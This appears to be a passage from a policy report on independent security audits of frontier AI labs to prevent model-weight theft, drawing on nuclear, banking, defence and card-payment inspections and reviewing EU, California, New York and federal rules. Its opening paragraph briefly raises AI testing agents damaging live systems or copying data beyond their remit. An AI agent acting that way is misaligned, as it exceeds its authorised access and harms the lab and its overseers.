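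These rules matter even more when the testers in a security audit use AI agents, because the agents would be attacking the lab's real network and could mistakenly damage live systems or copy something they shouldn't. Until auditors can reliably contain their agents, they should keep them away from any system that can read the real weights and have a person approve each step that could do lasting harm.

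## What do security inspections in other industries show?

Outside inspectors have checked security at nuclear plants, banks and military suppliers, so proposals for AI labs can draw on that experience. The public record gives a fairly good picture of what inspectors find, but provides much less evidence about whether their work prevents attacks.

The broadest comparison is RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which examines American security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, contractors with classified information, defence suppliers, cloud services, health records and payment cards. It also draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time.

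They concluded that a regime needs four elements, and gave examples of what happens when one is weak:

- An overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise. The US health department's investigative staff for patient privacy shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The rules cover more than a million organisations.
- Clear security requirements. The government went more than ten years without updating its computer-security guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.
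- A way to verify compliance. The health department at first let organisations assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.
- Enforcement. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. A 2005 law, passed after a huge blackout, added penalties.

A regime could have all four and still not stop attackers. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime gives the best security, because they found too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were. Their evidence is mostly about whether organisations follow the rules.

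Four of the industries are worth a closer look:

| | Nuclear plants | British banks | Defence suppliers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | A federal regulator | Private testers, overseen by regulators | Private assessors, until the Pentagon suspended the requirement | Private assessors and scanning firms; many small shops assess themselves |
| Which attacker | An assault force with abilities the regulator sets | States, gangs and insiders | None in particular | None in particular |
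| What follows a failure | Repairs; in serious cases, fines or a shutdown | Repairs that regulators supervise | No contracts that require the certificate | Fines, or losing the right to take cards |

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on each nuclear power plant every three years. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how they work. Inspectors first walk around the site and run drills on a model of it. They then plan attacks on its likely weak points, with help from serving members of the US military's special operations command. A mock assault force tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear replaces real weapons, and a separate guard force protects the plant during the exercise.

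In 2025 the NRC held 33 of these exercises, at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. It judged the guards' performance effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Since 2018 it has judged performance ineffective in zero to two exercises a year, eight in total.

This is a good record, but the guards have some advantages. They know an attack is coming, because the briefings and drills happen first. They also prepare for a "design-basis threat", which defines the number of attackers, and the equipment and tactics, that a plant must be able to defeat. American rules state that a plant doesn't have to withstand an attack by a foreign government. Real armed assaults on American plants are too rare to show whether the exercises deter anyone.

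The NRC rated all eight failures "Green", which means they had very low security significance and needed no further action once the plant had fixed the problem. That seems lenient, given that the guards couldn't show that their plan for defending a reactor worked. But the details are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the rating was fair.

Nuclear power plants had more trouble with cybersecurity than with defending against armed attackers. Inspectors completed 285 security inspections at the plants in 2025. Only 26 covered cybersecurity, but these produced 41 of the 61 findings. Almost all the findings were minor, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects fewer as the plants' programmes mature. Still, an AI lab shouldn't assume that good physical security means its network is secure.

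The mock attacks are about to become less independent. A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. After the cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC plans to stop running its own exercise and instead watch a single one run by the plant. A plant that plans both the attack and the defence may choose an attack it can beat, even without meaning to.

### Secret tests of banks

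Britain's financial regulators have used CBEST, a scheme of threat-led tests, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participants, says a test usually starts when a regulator asks a bank or other important financial firm to take one. A firm can also volunteer, and a regulator may ask for a test after an incident. The firm hires one company to work out who would attack it and how, and another to carry out the attacks. The small control group that knows about the test must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects that anyone else has found out. The whole process takes 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks of testing.

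Both companies need accreditation from CREST, an industry body that also certifies the individuals who manage the intelligence work and the simulated attack. The firm still chooses and pays its testers, but it can't pick an unqualified one, and the regulator normally sees the unredacted results. Regulators also strongly encourage firms to switch testers between assessments, and ask for an explanation if they don't. These rules are a sensible compromise for AI audits, at least until someone sets up a fund to pay auditors.

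The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password, so 469 is not the number of break-ins. CBEST has no pass mark, and the summary doesn't give the number of firms that lost control of a critical system.

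Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms hadn't installed updates, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some help desks barely checked who was calling. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* pointed out that such gaps persist even in some of the most heavily regulated institutions in the world. The firms had also rated their own work on threat intelligence, and their average score was above the target in every area.

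The regulators test different firms each year, and good testers will nearly always find something, so these results don't show that a decade of CBEST testing has achieved little. To know whether CBEST prevents real breaches, someone would have to compare firms that took the test with similar firms that didn't, and the regulators haven't published such a comparison. If large banks with experienced security teams keep passwords in spreadsheets, a first test of a fast-growing AI lab will probably find the same.

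The European Union has gone further by making such tests a legal duty. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by regulators to take a threat-led test at least every three years. The tests follow TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank. Testers must carry insurance and either be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. Some firms may use their own staff as testers, but must use outsiders for at least every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders. These rules are too new to have much of a record.

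### Defence suppliers

Since 2017, the US Defense Department has required suppliers with sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security controls. At first it relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. According to Mitch and colleagues, its inspector general checked a sample of suppliers in 2019 and found that they did not consistently apply the controls. Problems included logins that didn't require a second proof of identity and poor protection of the sensitive information.

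The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many suppliers would need a certificate from an outside assessor to win contracts. The first phase, based mainly on self-assessment, started in November 2025. Outside certification was due to spread to new contracts from 10 November 2026.

On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme, CMMC, but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials feared that the cost would drive small companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion.

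*Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also blamed a shortage of assessors. Companies that sell compliance services disagree about whether there is a shortage. Coalfire Federal warned of a growing backlog in *The CMMC Capacity Crunch Has Quietly Started*, with tens of thousands of suppliers soon to need certificates. In its *Federal Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026), Secureframe counted 104 authorised firms and 988 certified assessors in May, and calculated that they were working at well under half their realistic capacity. Summit 7 blamed suppliers who had not prepared in *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026).

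Both sides may be right. There may have been enough assessors for the suppliers who were ready in 2026, but far too few for all those who would soon have needed a certificate. By July, 1,717 suppliers had the main certificate, including 279 who got it in June, the best month since the rollout began. At June's rate, reaching even 20,000 would take more than five years, or nearly three if assessors could work twice as fast.

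Suppliers, who would have paid for the audits, welcomed the pause. The department received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the programme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. In October a task force outlined several short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

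Suppliers that lie about their security in the meantime risk legal action. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026) explains that they have to mark each control as met or not met in a government system, which keeps the scores for six years. The Justice Department has reached settlements with contractors that claimed security they didn't have, and whistleblowers can report false scores. BDO sells CMMC services, so it has an interest in stressing this risk. Still, requiring similar claims from AI labs would be useful, because prosecutors can use a signed, detailed claim as evidence even if no auditor ever visits.

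Nobody knows yet whether certification reduces breaches. The suppliers with certificates got them before the rule took full effect, and they were probably already more careful than the rest.

### Payment cards

The big card networks wrote a security standard because one careless shop can expose customers of many banks. The standard has 12 main requirements. A company that can't meet one as written may use another measure if it shows that the substitute works as well. Large merchants hire an approved assessor, and approved scanning firms check systems over the internet for weaknesses.

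Some of those scans were poor. For a 2020 paper, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a website with known flaws and had six scanning services examine it. Five of the services didn't meet the card industry's own guidelines for scanners and certified sites that still had serious weaknesses. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them.

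Thieves have also stolen data from companies that had recently passed a security audit. Heartland, a card payment processor, passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had broken into its network, and prosecutors later said they had stolen about 130 million card numbers. Target received its certificate in September 2013. About two months later, attackers who had got in through its heating contractor began collecting customers' card details.

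After the Heartland breach, a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time it was breached. This may have been true, but it is a weak defence of the audits. Investigators who search a network after a theft will usually find some broken rule. If every breach proves that the company wasn't really compliant, nobody can rely on a certificate beforehand.

If a company is breached after a clean audit, the assessor may have missed something, the company may have become careless afterwards, or the standard may have been too weak. Each problem needs a different remedy, so an auditor of AI labs should keep a detailed record of what it tested and when. If someone steals a model, investigators can then use the record to tell these explanations apart.

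### How far the comparison holds for AI labs

Very few companies build frontier AI, which removes the problem that did most to stop CMMC. An overseer with six labs doesn't need hundreds of assessors, and a lab that can afford to train a frontier model can afford an audit. Mitch and colleagues expect that having so few labs will allow closer and more tailored oversight. But the overseer will learn slowly. With one major test per lab each year, it would need more than five years to collect as many results as the NRC got from its 33 exercises in 2025. It won't have useful statistics for a long time, so it should expect to rely on detailed accounts of individual failures.

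AI labs also change much faster than the industries that inspectors are used to. A reactor changes little in three years, while a lab that kept up the pace Gomez and colleagues reported would release about ten major models in that time, and two or three during a single CBEST assessment. The three-year cycle therefore doesn't suit AI labs, and Davies's complaint about CMMC applies more strongly to AI.

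No case here shows that a private company can keep out a determined state. Nuclear plants don't have to, and CBEST only uses commercial testers to imitate one. But AI labs could adopt the NRC's practice of writing down which attacker a site must defeat. A lab and its auditor could then argue about whether the defences work without also arguing about which attacker they must stop. The nuclear rules also make the government responsible for stopping some attackers. For AI, that responsibility probably begins somewhere around SL4, where a lab would need government help anyway.

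The NRC can judge guards at nuclear plants by whether they keep intruders away from vital equipment, but an AI lab has to let researchers and engineers work with its most valuable asset every day. Labs are more like contractors that handle classified information, whose employees also need daily access to things a spy would want to copy. The main worry for these contractors is foreign intelligence services. The government vets their staff, sets detailed rules and can withdraw a company's permission to do classified work, and people who deliberately leak information can go to prison.

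This is probably the best model for SL4 and SL5, but it is also one of the hardest to assess from outside because much of the evidence is secret. In one well-known failure, Edward Snowden copied a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency while working for such contractors with a top-secret clearance. Vetting and the threat of prison did not stop him, so a lab would also need technical limits on what any one person can copy.

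The most important difference is that a model theft can easily go unnoticed, because AI labs can't count on the warnings that fuel facilities and shops get. If someone steals uranium from a fuel facility, the inventory no longer adds up. Card numbers, like models, can be copied without going missing, but criminals soon use them, and banks can trace the fraud back to the shop.

Hidden thefts would also make an inspection regime harder to sustain. The 2003 blackout, which cut power to tens of millions of people, helped persuade Congress to make the grid's security rules compulsory. No comparable disaster had prompted the chemical plant rules, and Congress let them lapse in 2023. If a state quietly copied a lab's best model, there might be no public event to remind people why the audits exist, and lawmakers would be much more receptive to the labs' complaints about the cost.

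## What would make labs accept security audits and act on them?

Security costs a lab money and slows its research, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. The lab therefore has good reasons to protect its models, but not as well as the public would want. Governments could close that gap by making strong security and audits compulsory. So far they have mostly asked labs to describe their security, and have rarely required anyone to check it.

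### Where a lab's own interest stops

Suppose a security programme costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the lab $600 million in lost business, the programme saves the lab $30 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. If the same theft would also cost everyone else $5 billion, the programme saves society as a whole $280 million a year on average. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a lab that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on security than would be best for society.

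Self-interest gives labs the most reason to guard against theft by commercial rivals. They will pay a good deal to keep competitors from getting their research secrets or newest models. They have much less to lose from thieves who would never compete for their customers. A terrorist group with a stolen model takes no sales from the lab, and if a state uses the model only inside its own agencies, the lab may never find out. A lab also loses less when an older model is stolen, even if that model is still dangerous.

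Competition also weakens labs' incentive to improve security. Mitch and colleagues point out that labs have the money and skill to secure themselves, and that several have published security commitments. But a lab in a race may see security as a delay, especially if it thinks its rivals are skimping on security. Each lab might prefer all labs to be secure and still not want to go first.

Customers can't see most of a lab's security, so they can't reward it. An audit would give a secure lab evidence to show them. A lab that expects to fail has good reason to refuse, so voluntary audits will tend to attract the labs that need them least.

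### What the law requires now

A law can require a lab to have good security, to publish a security policy, to report a theft, or to undergo an audit. Politicians often talk about these duties as if they came together, but a lab can have one without the others. This is roughly how things stood in early December 2026:

| | Have good security | Publish a policy | Report a theft | Undergo an outside audit |
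|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes | A summary, where needed | Yes, within 5 days under the Code | No, but the Code calls for outside security reviews |
| California's SB 53 | No set standard, but labs must follow their own policy | Yes | Only if it leads to death or injury, within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Yes | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |
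| US federal law | No general duty | No | No general duty | No |

Only the EU directly requires developers to secure their models. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a lab keeps entirely to itself.

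The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty. A lab that signs it must set a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the lab should expect. The lab decides whether that last group includes foreign intelligence services. The Code also exempts models that are less capable than one anybody can already download. This is sensible, since stealing such a model would achieve little.

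According to the 2025 policy memo *AI Audits*, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a lab to include the results of any independent security review in its report on each model, or explain why it has none. A lab can therefore follow the Code without an independent review if the EU's AI Office accepts its explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

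Anthropic signed the Code, but the company excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it says it can stop. The Code requires a lab's security goal to cover insiders but doesn't specify their skill level. An audit against the lab's own goal would not settle whether the goal is ambitious enough, so the AI Office will have to decide.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the lab protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for that protection. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what the 100-person security team that RAND recommends at security level 4 (SL4) costs for a week.

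SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a lab would not have to tell California if a foreign state quietly copied its best model, even though governments worry about this kind of theft most.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. So far, the security of model weights relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to improve its ability to make assessments and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

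Congress has set no security standard for AI labs. On 29 September 2026 the White House instead published an accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

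The administration chose to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, a preference the vice president praised (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The industry accord may still help make audits normal, but a lab that fears what an audit would find faces no legal penalty for putting it off.

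### Why lawmakers dropped audits

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. A bill called SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and protect their models against sophisticated attackers. It would also have required an off switch, but only for copies the developer controlled, since a developer could hardly switch off a stolen copy.

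Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of using size to measure danger, but a much weaker one of the audits, because thieves have the most to gain from the models that cost the most to build.

Later bills lost their audit requirements before they passed. An early draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement on 2 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally required a yearly audit and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, but both were dropped. *AI Audits* attributes these changes to a wish to pass the bills more smoothly. Without audits, the laws are also easier to carry out and pose less risk to trade secrets.

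Labs also objected to state laws that each set their own definitions and deadlines. *AI Audits* answers that a lab could prepare one set of evidence, based on the EU Code, and add whatever else each state requires. That would work reasonably well for documents, but it would help less if two states required different auditors to attack the same live systems.

Two state bills from 2025, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, would have required labs to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to everything they reasonably needed. The lab would have had to publish the report within 90 days, explain any redactions, and keep an unredacted copy for the state's attorney general. The Michigan bill would also have required the auditor to have experts on corporate compliance and AI model safety, but it didn't mention people who know how to break into a network.

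Under both bills, the auditor would mainly have checked whether the lab followed its own safety and security protocol. A lab that promised to stop only amateur hackers could have passed easily. An audit requirement therefore needs a minimum security standard, or labs will have a reason to promise less.

Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that will start in 2028, according to MINT Research. Michigan's bill appears not to have become law. Singer and colleagues mention New York and Illinois, but not Michigan, as states with frameworks inspired by California's.

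### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways for the United States to improve security at AI labs:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Lightest |

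These ratings are judgements based on how such regimes work in other industries, not measurements. More security always means a heavier burden in these ratings, so a government can't use the table to decide how much security is worth the burden. Mitch and colleagues say that the answer depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. A government that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously has good reason to choose binding standards.

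Under the binding option, Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. The regulator would sort labs into three tiers by how much computing they used to train a model. Labs in the top tier (above 10^26 operations) would have to defend against attacks by states and undergo regular audits and government penetration tests. The regulator could send in teams from the NSA or from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which already test defence contractors for free. Labs would report serious security incidents within 72 hours.

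Computing power is easy to measure but a poor long-term guide to danger, because developers keep learning to train better models with less of it. A lab with a very capable model might therefore fall in the middle tier, where the rules require only basic controls and a yearly audit. The regulator would need to be able to move such a lab up a tier based on what its model can do.

Only labs that want government business would need authorisation for federal use, and a lab could withdraw if the rules became too strict. Under the third option, an industry body would certify labs and could expel those that failed. Labs might respect rules they had helped to write, but the body would have little power over a member that preferred to leave.

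Voluntary cooperation is the weakest option on its own, but it gives labs things they want and can't easily buy, such as intelligence about foreign attackers, government testers and help with vetting staff. Labs need this kind of help to reach SL4 or SL5. A government could offer it in return for labs accepting audits, which would make a binding regime easier for them to support. Combining voluntary cooperation with a binding regime looks better than any of the four options alone.

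### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic wants some of these duties written into law. Its June *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that large developers maintain a security programme that protects against outsiders and insiders, describe it publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request. They would also run regular penetration tests and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and which they had fixed. They would have to report any theft of weights to the agency within 15 days, whether or not anyone had died, which would close the gap in California's law.

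Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework as going further than state law, partly because developers would have to engage independent evaluators. But those evaluators would assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They could ask about safeguards, but nothing clearly requires them to test whether someone could steal the weights. The lab could run the penetration tests itself or hire a firm of its choice. The framework would therefore require security measures and reports about them, but not the independent security audit that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

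Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more. In June, he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. The plan would let the government block risky training, and it includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

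That sixty-day wait would be a natural time to check security, because the lab would have a valuable new model but would not yet be using it for its most important work. Sixty days is too short for a full audit, since a CBEST test of a bank takes at least nine months. But an auditor who already knew the lab could confirm that nobody had made extra copies of the model and that the limits on outgoing data still worked.

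The proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage, often to keep out competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In September, Karpf (2026) had raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

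The objection is partly valid for security. Much of the cost is fixed, so a $50 million security team is a small expense for a leading lab but ruinous for a start-up. To deal with this, Anthropic's framework covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. A company just below those limits would still face a steep cost if it grew past them, but most small firms would be exempt.

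One test for capture is whether the company proposing a rule already meets it. The reviews the Financial Times reported in December put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, so a binding requirement to reach SL4 would hurt both of them at first. Anthropic's framework is less demanding, stating that security should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise" without naming a level. A vague duty that the largest labs help to interpret would deserve much more suspicion than a demanding one they don't yet meet.

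### Procurement, insurance and liability

Governments can also use their position as customers to influence labs. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public procurement, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. This approach has the longest track record, but its results are mixed. The Pentagon got more than 1,700 suppliers certified before it suspended its certification rule. FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services, was so slow to authorise new providers that some federal agencies used unapproved services instead.

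Existing approvals are also too narrow to prevent theft. Federal agencies can use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues note that this doesn't require the developer to apply the same controls to its internal systems. A thief could steal the weights from a research cluster that no government customer uses, so a purchasing rule meant to prevent theft has to cover every copy of the model.

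Insurers could refuse to cover a careless lab or charge it more. Cyber insurers already ask applicants about basic controls such as two-step logins. But insurers must first be willing to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and to require frontier labs that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

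An insurer has reason to demand better security only against losses it might have to pay for. If a stolen model harms the public and the lab isn't legally liable, the insurer owes nothing. Insurance can therefore do little to reduce that harm unless the law first makes the lab liable for it.

Making a lab pay for harm done with its stolen model would be difficult. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital. The hospital would have to show which model they used, that it came from this lab, and that the lab should pay for a crime committed by someone else. It might never be able to identify the model. The harm could also be larger than the lab could pay, and a company that can go bankrupt has little reason to guard against losses greater than it can pay.

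Legal action can lead to audits after an ordinary data breach. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. In a 2019 settlement with US authorities, it agreed to pay at least $575 million and have outsiders assess its security every two years. But Equifax's victims and the source of the data were easy to identify.

Liability can also discourage a lab from asking for an audit. After a breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank in 2020 to give the people suing it a report by the security firm it had hired to investigate. A lab's lawyers might reasonably worry that a frank audit would also become evidence. A law could reduce this problem by protecting labs that fix what the auditor finds, while treating an ignored warning as strong evidence of negligence.

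### After a failed audit

Suppose an auditor discovers that a contractor's account can copy the weights of a lab's newest model, and three months later it still can. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the full report would go to the lab's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. California law doesn't require the lab to tell anyone else. If the lab's published framework said that contractors had no such access, the state's attorney general could sue the lab, but would first have to find out about the access. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, so the state might learn of it only from a worried engineer.

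Under Mitch and colleagues' binding option, the regulator would give the lab a plan with deadlines, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one, and check on progress every month. A lab that missed its deadlines would face fines, which in their example start at $10 million for critical violations, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continues. For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could halt the training or deployment of frontier models until the lab fixed the problem. It could also name the lab publicly.

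A lab's total fines would be capped at a fixed share of its annual revenue, such as 2%. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days, and further delay would add no fines. After that, the regulator would need the power to halt some of the lab's activities.

If the regulator only bans the lab from offering the model to customers, the weights stay on the same servers and the contractor can still copy them. The European Commission, for example, can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but that doesn't protect weights stored in Texas. For a security failure, the regulator should first protect the weights. It could order the lab to close the account, delete spare copies and move the rest to a network with no outside connection. If the lab couldn't do this, it could encrypt the weights and keep them offline until its defences were ready. That would make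 them much harder to steal while preserving an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The lab should also have to pause training of any stronger model on the same insecure systems. Otherwise it would soon have something more valuable to lose. Mitch and colleagues' plan would allow such a pause. Anthropic's June framework probably wouldn't, at least not because of a failed security test. It lists four violations that could lead an agency to restrict models:

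- The developer hasn't completed or published its required reports and evaluations.
- Its evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- An assessment found that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four covered categories.

A lawyer could argue that a badly guarded model falls under the last item, since Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes how a company stores its models. But the phrase "as deployed" makes this doubtful, especially for a model the lab uses only internally. If Congress adopts something like this framework, it should add failure to protect the weights as a fifth violation.

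A government may also hesitate to use such powers. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries seldom impose their harshest penalties and prefer to get problems fixed. Shutting down a model with hundreds of millions of users would anger many people who had never heard of the audit. A licence that expires unless the lab passes an audit would put the burden on the lab. Under one version of Anthropic's framework, by contrast, the agency would have to sue first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a plant's licence, which makes its requests for repairs harder to ignore.

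A lab that could lose its licence over one bad finding will fight for a narrow audit and hide what it can. The regulator should therefore be lenient about weaknesses that the lab reports and repairs on time. It should save its harshest penalties for concealment and missed deadlines, which are also much easier to prove in court than bad security.

### Labs in other countries

A national audit regime can secure only some of the models worth stealing. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, each with a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one model is stolen that year. If one country's audits cut its lab's risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to about 21%. If all three labs are audited and improve as much, it falls to 6%. National audits would help even less if thieves could choose their target, since they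 would go for the weakest lab.

Auditing American labs achieves much more if they are well ahead, because a thief who robs a foreign lab then gets a weaker model. This benefit lasts until another lab catches up or someone publishes equally good weights. The case for a country acting alone therefore depends on the size of its labs' lead, and the country should expect to benefit only for months.

A lab anywhere in the world has to follow the EU's security rules if it offers a sufficiently capable model in Europe. But the EU can't easily inspect a data centre in China, and no public law is likely to reach a military project. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous foreign model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

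Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other that someone had stolen a model, which would help both prepare, but it is unclear whether either government would admit to such a loss. Other campaigners want an agreement to slow AI down, and Brundage and colleagues designed their highest assurance level partly to check compliance with such agreements.

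Security is an unusually hard subject for mutual inspection. An American inspector who learned how a Chinese lab guards its weights would be useful to American spies, and a Chinese inspector at an American lab would be just as useful to Chinese spies. Both governments would be safer if criminals couldn't steal from the other's labs, but each may want its own intelligence service to be able to get in. An agreement that every lab should reach SL3 therefore seems possible, while one that every lab should reach SL5 would require both governments to give up that ability.

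Nuclear security is a workable model for the lower level. Under an international convention, each government is responsible for guarding its own nuclear material. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended the convention's protection rules to cover material inside a country as well as in transit between countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to review a country's security only if that country invites them. For AI, each government could appoint auditors it trusts, hold its labs to a common minimum standard and tell other governments only whether the labs had passed. Other countries would have to take much of this on trust, but they would know what each government had promised.
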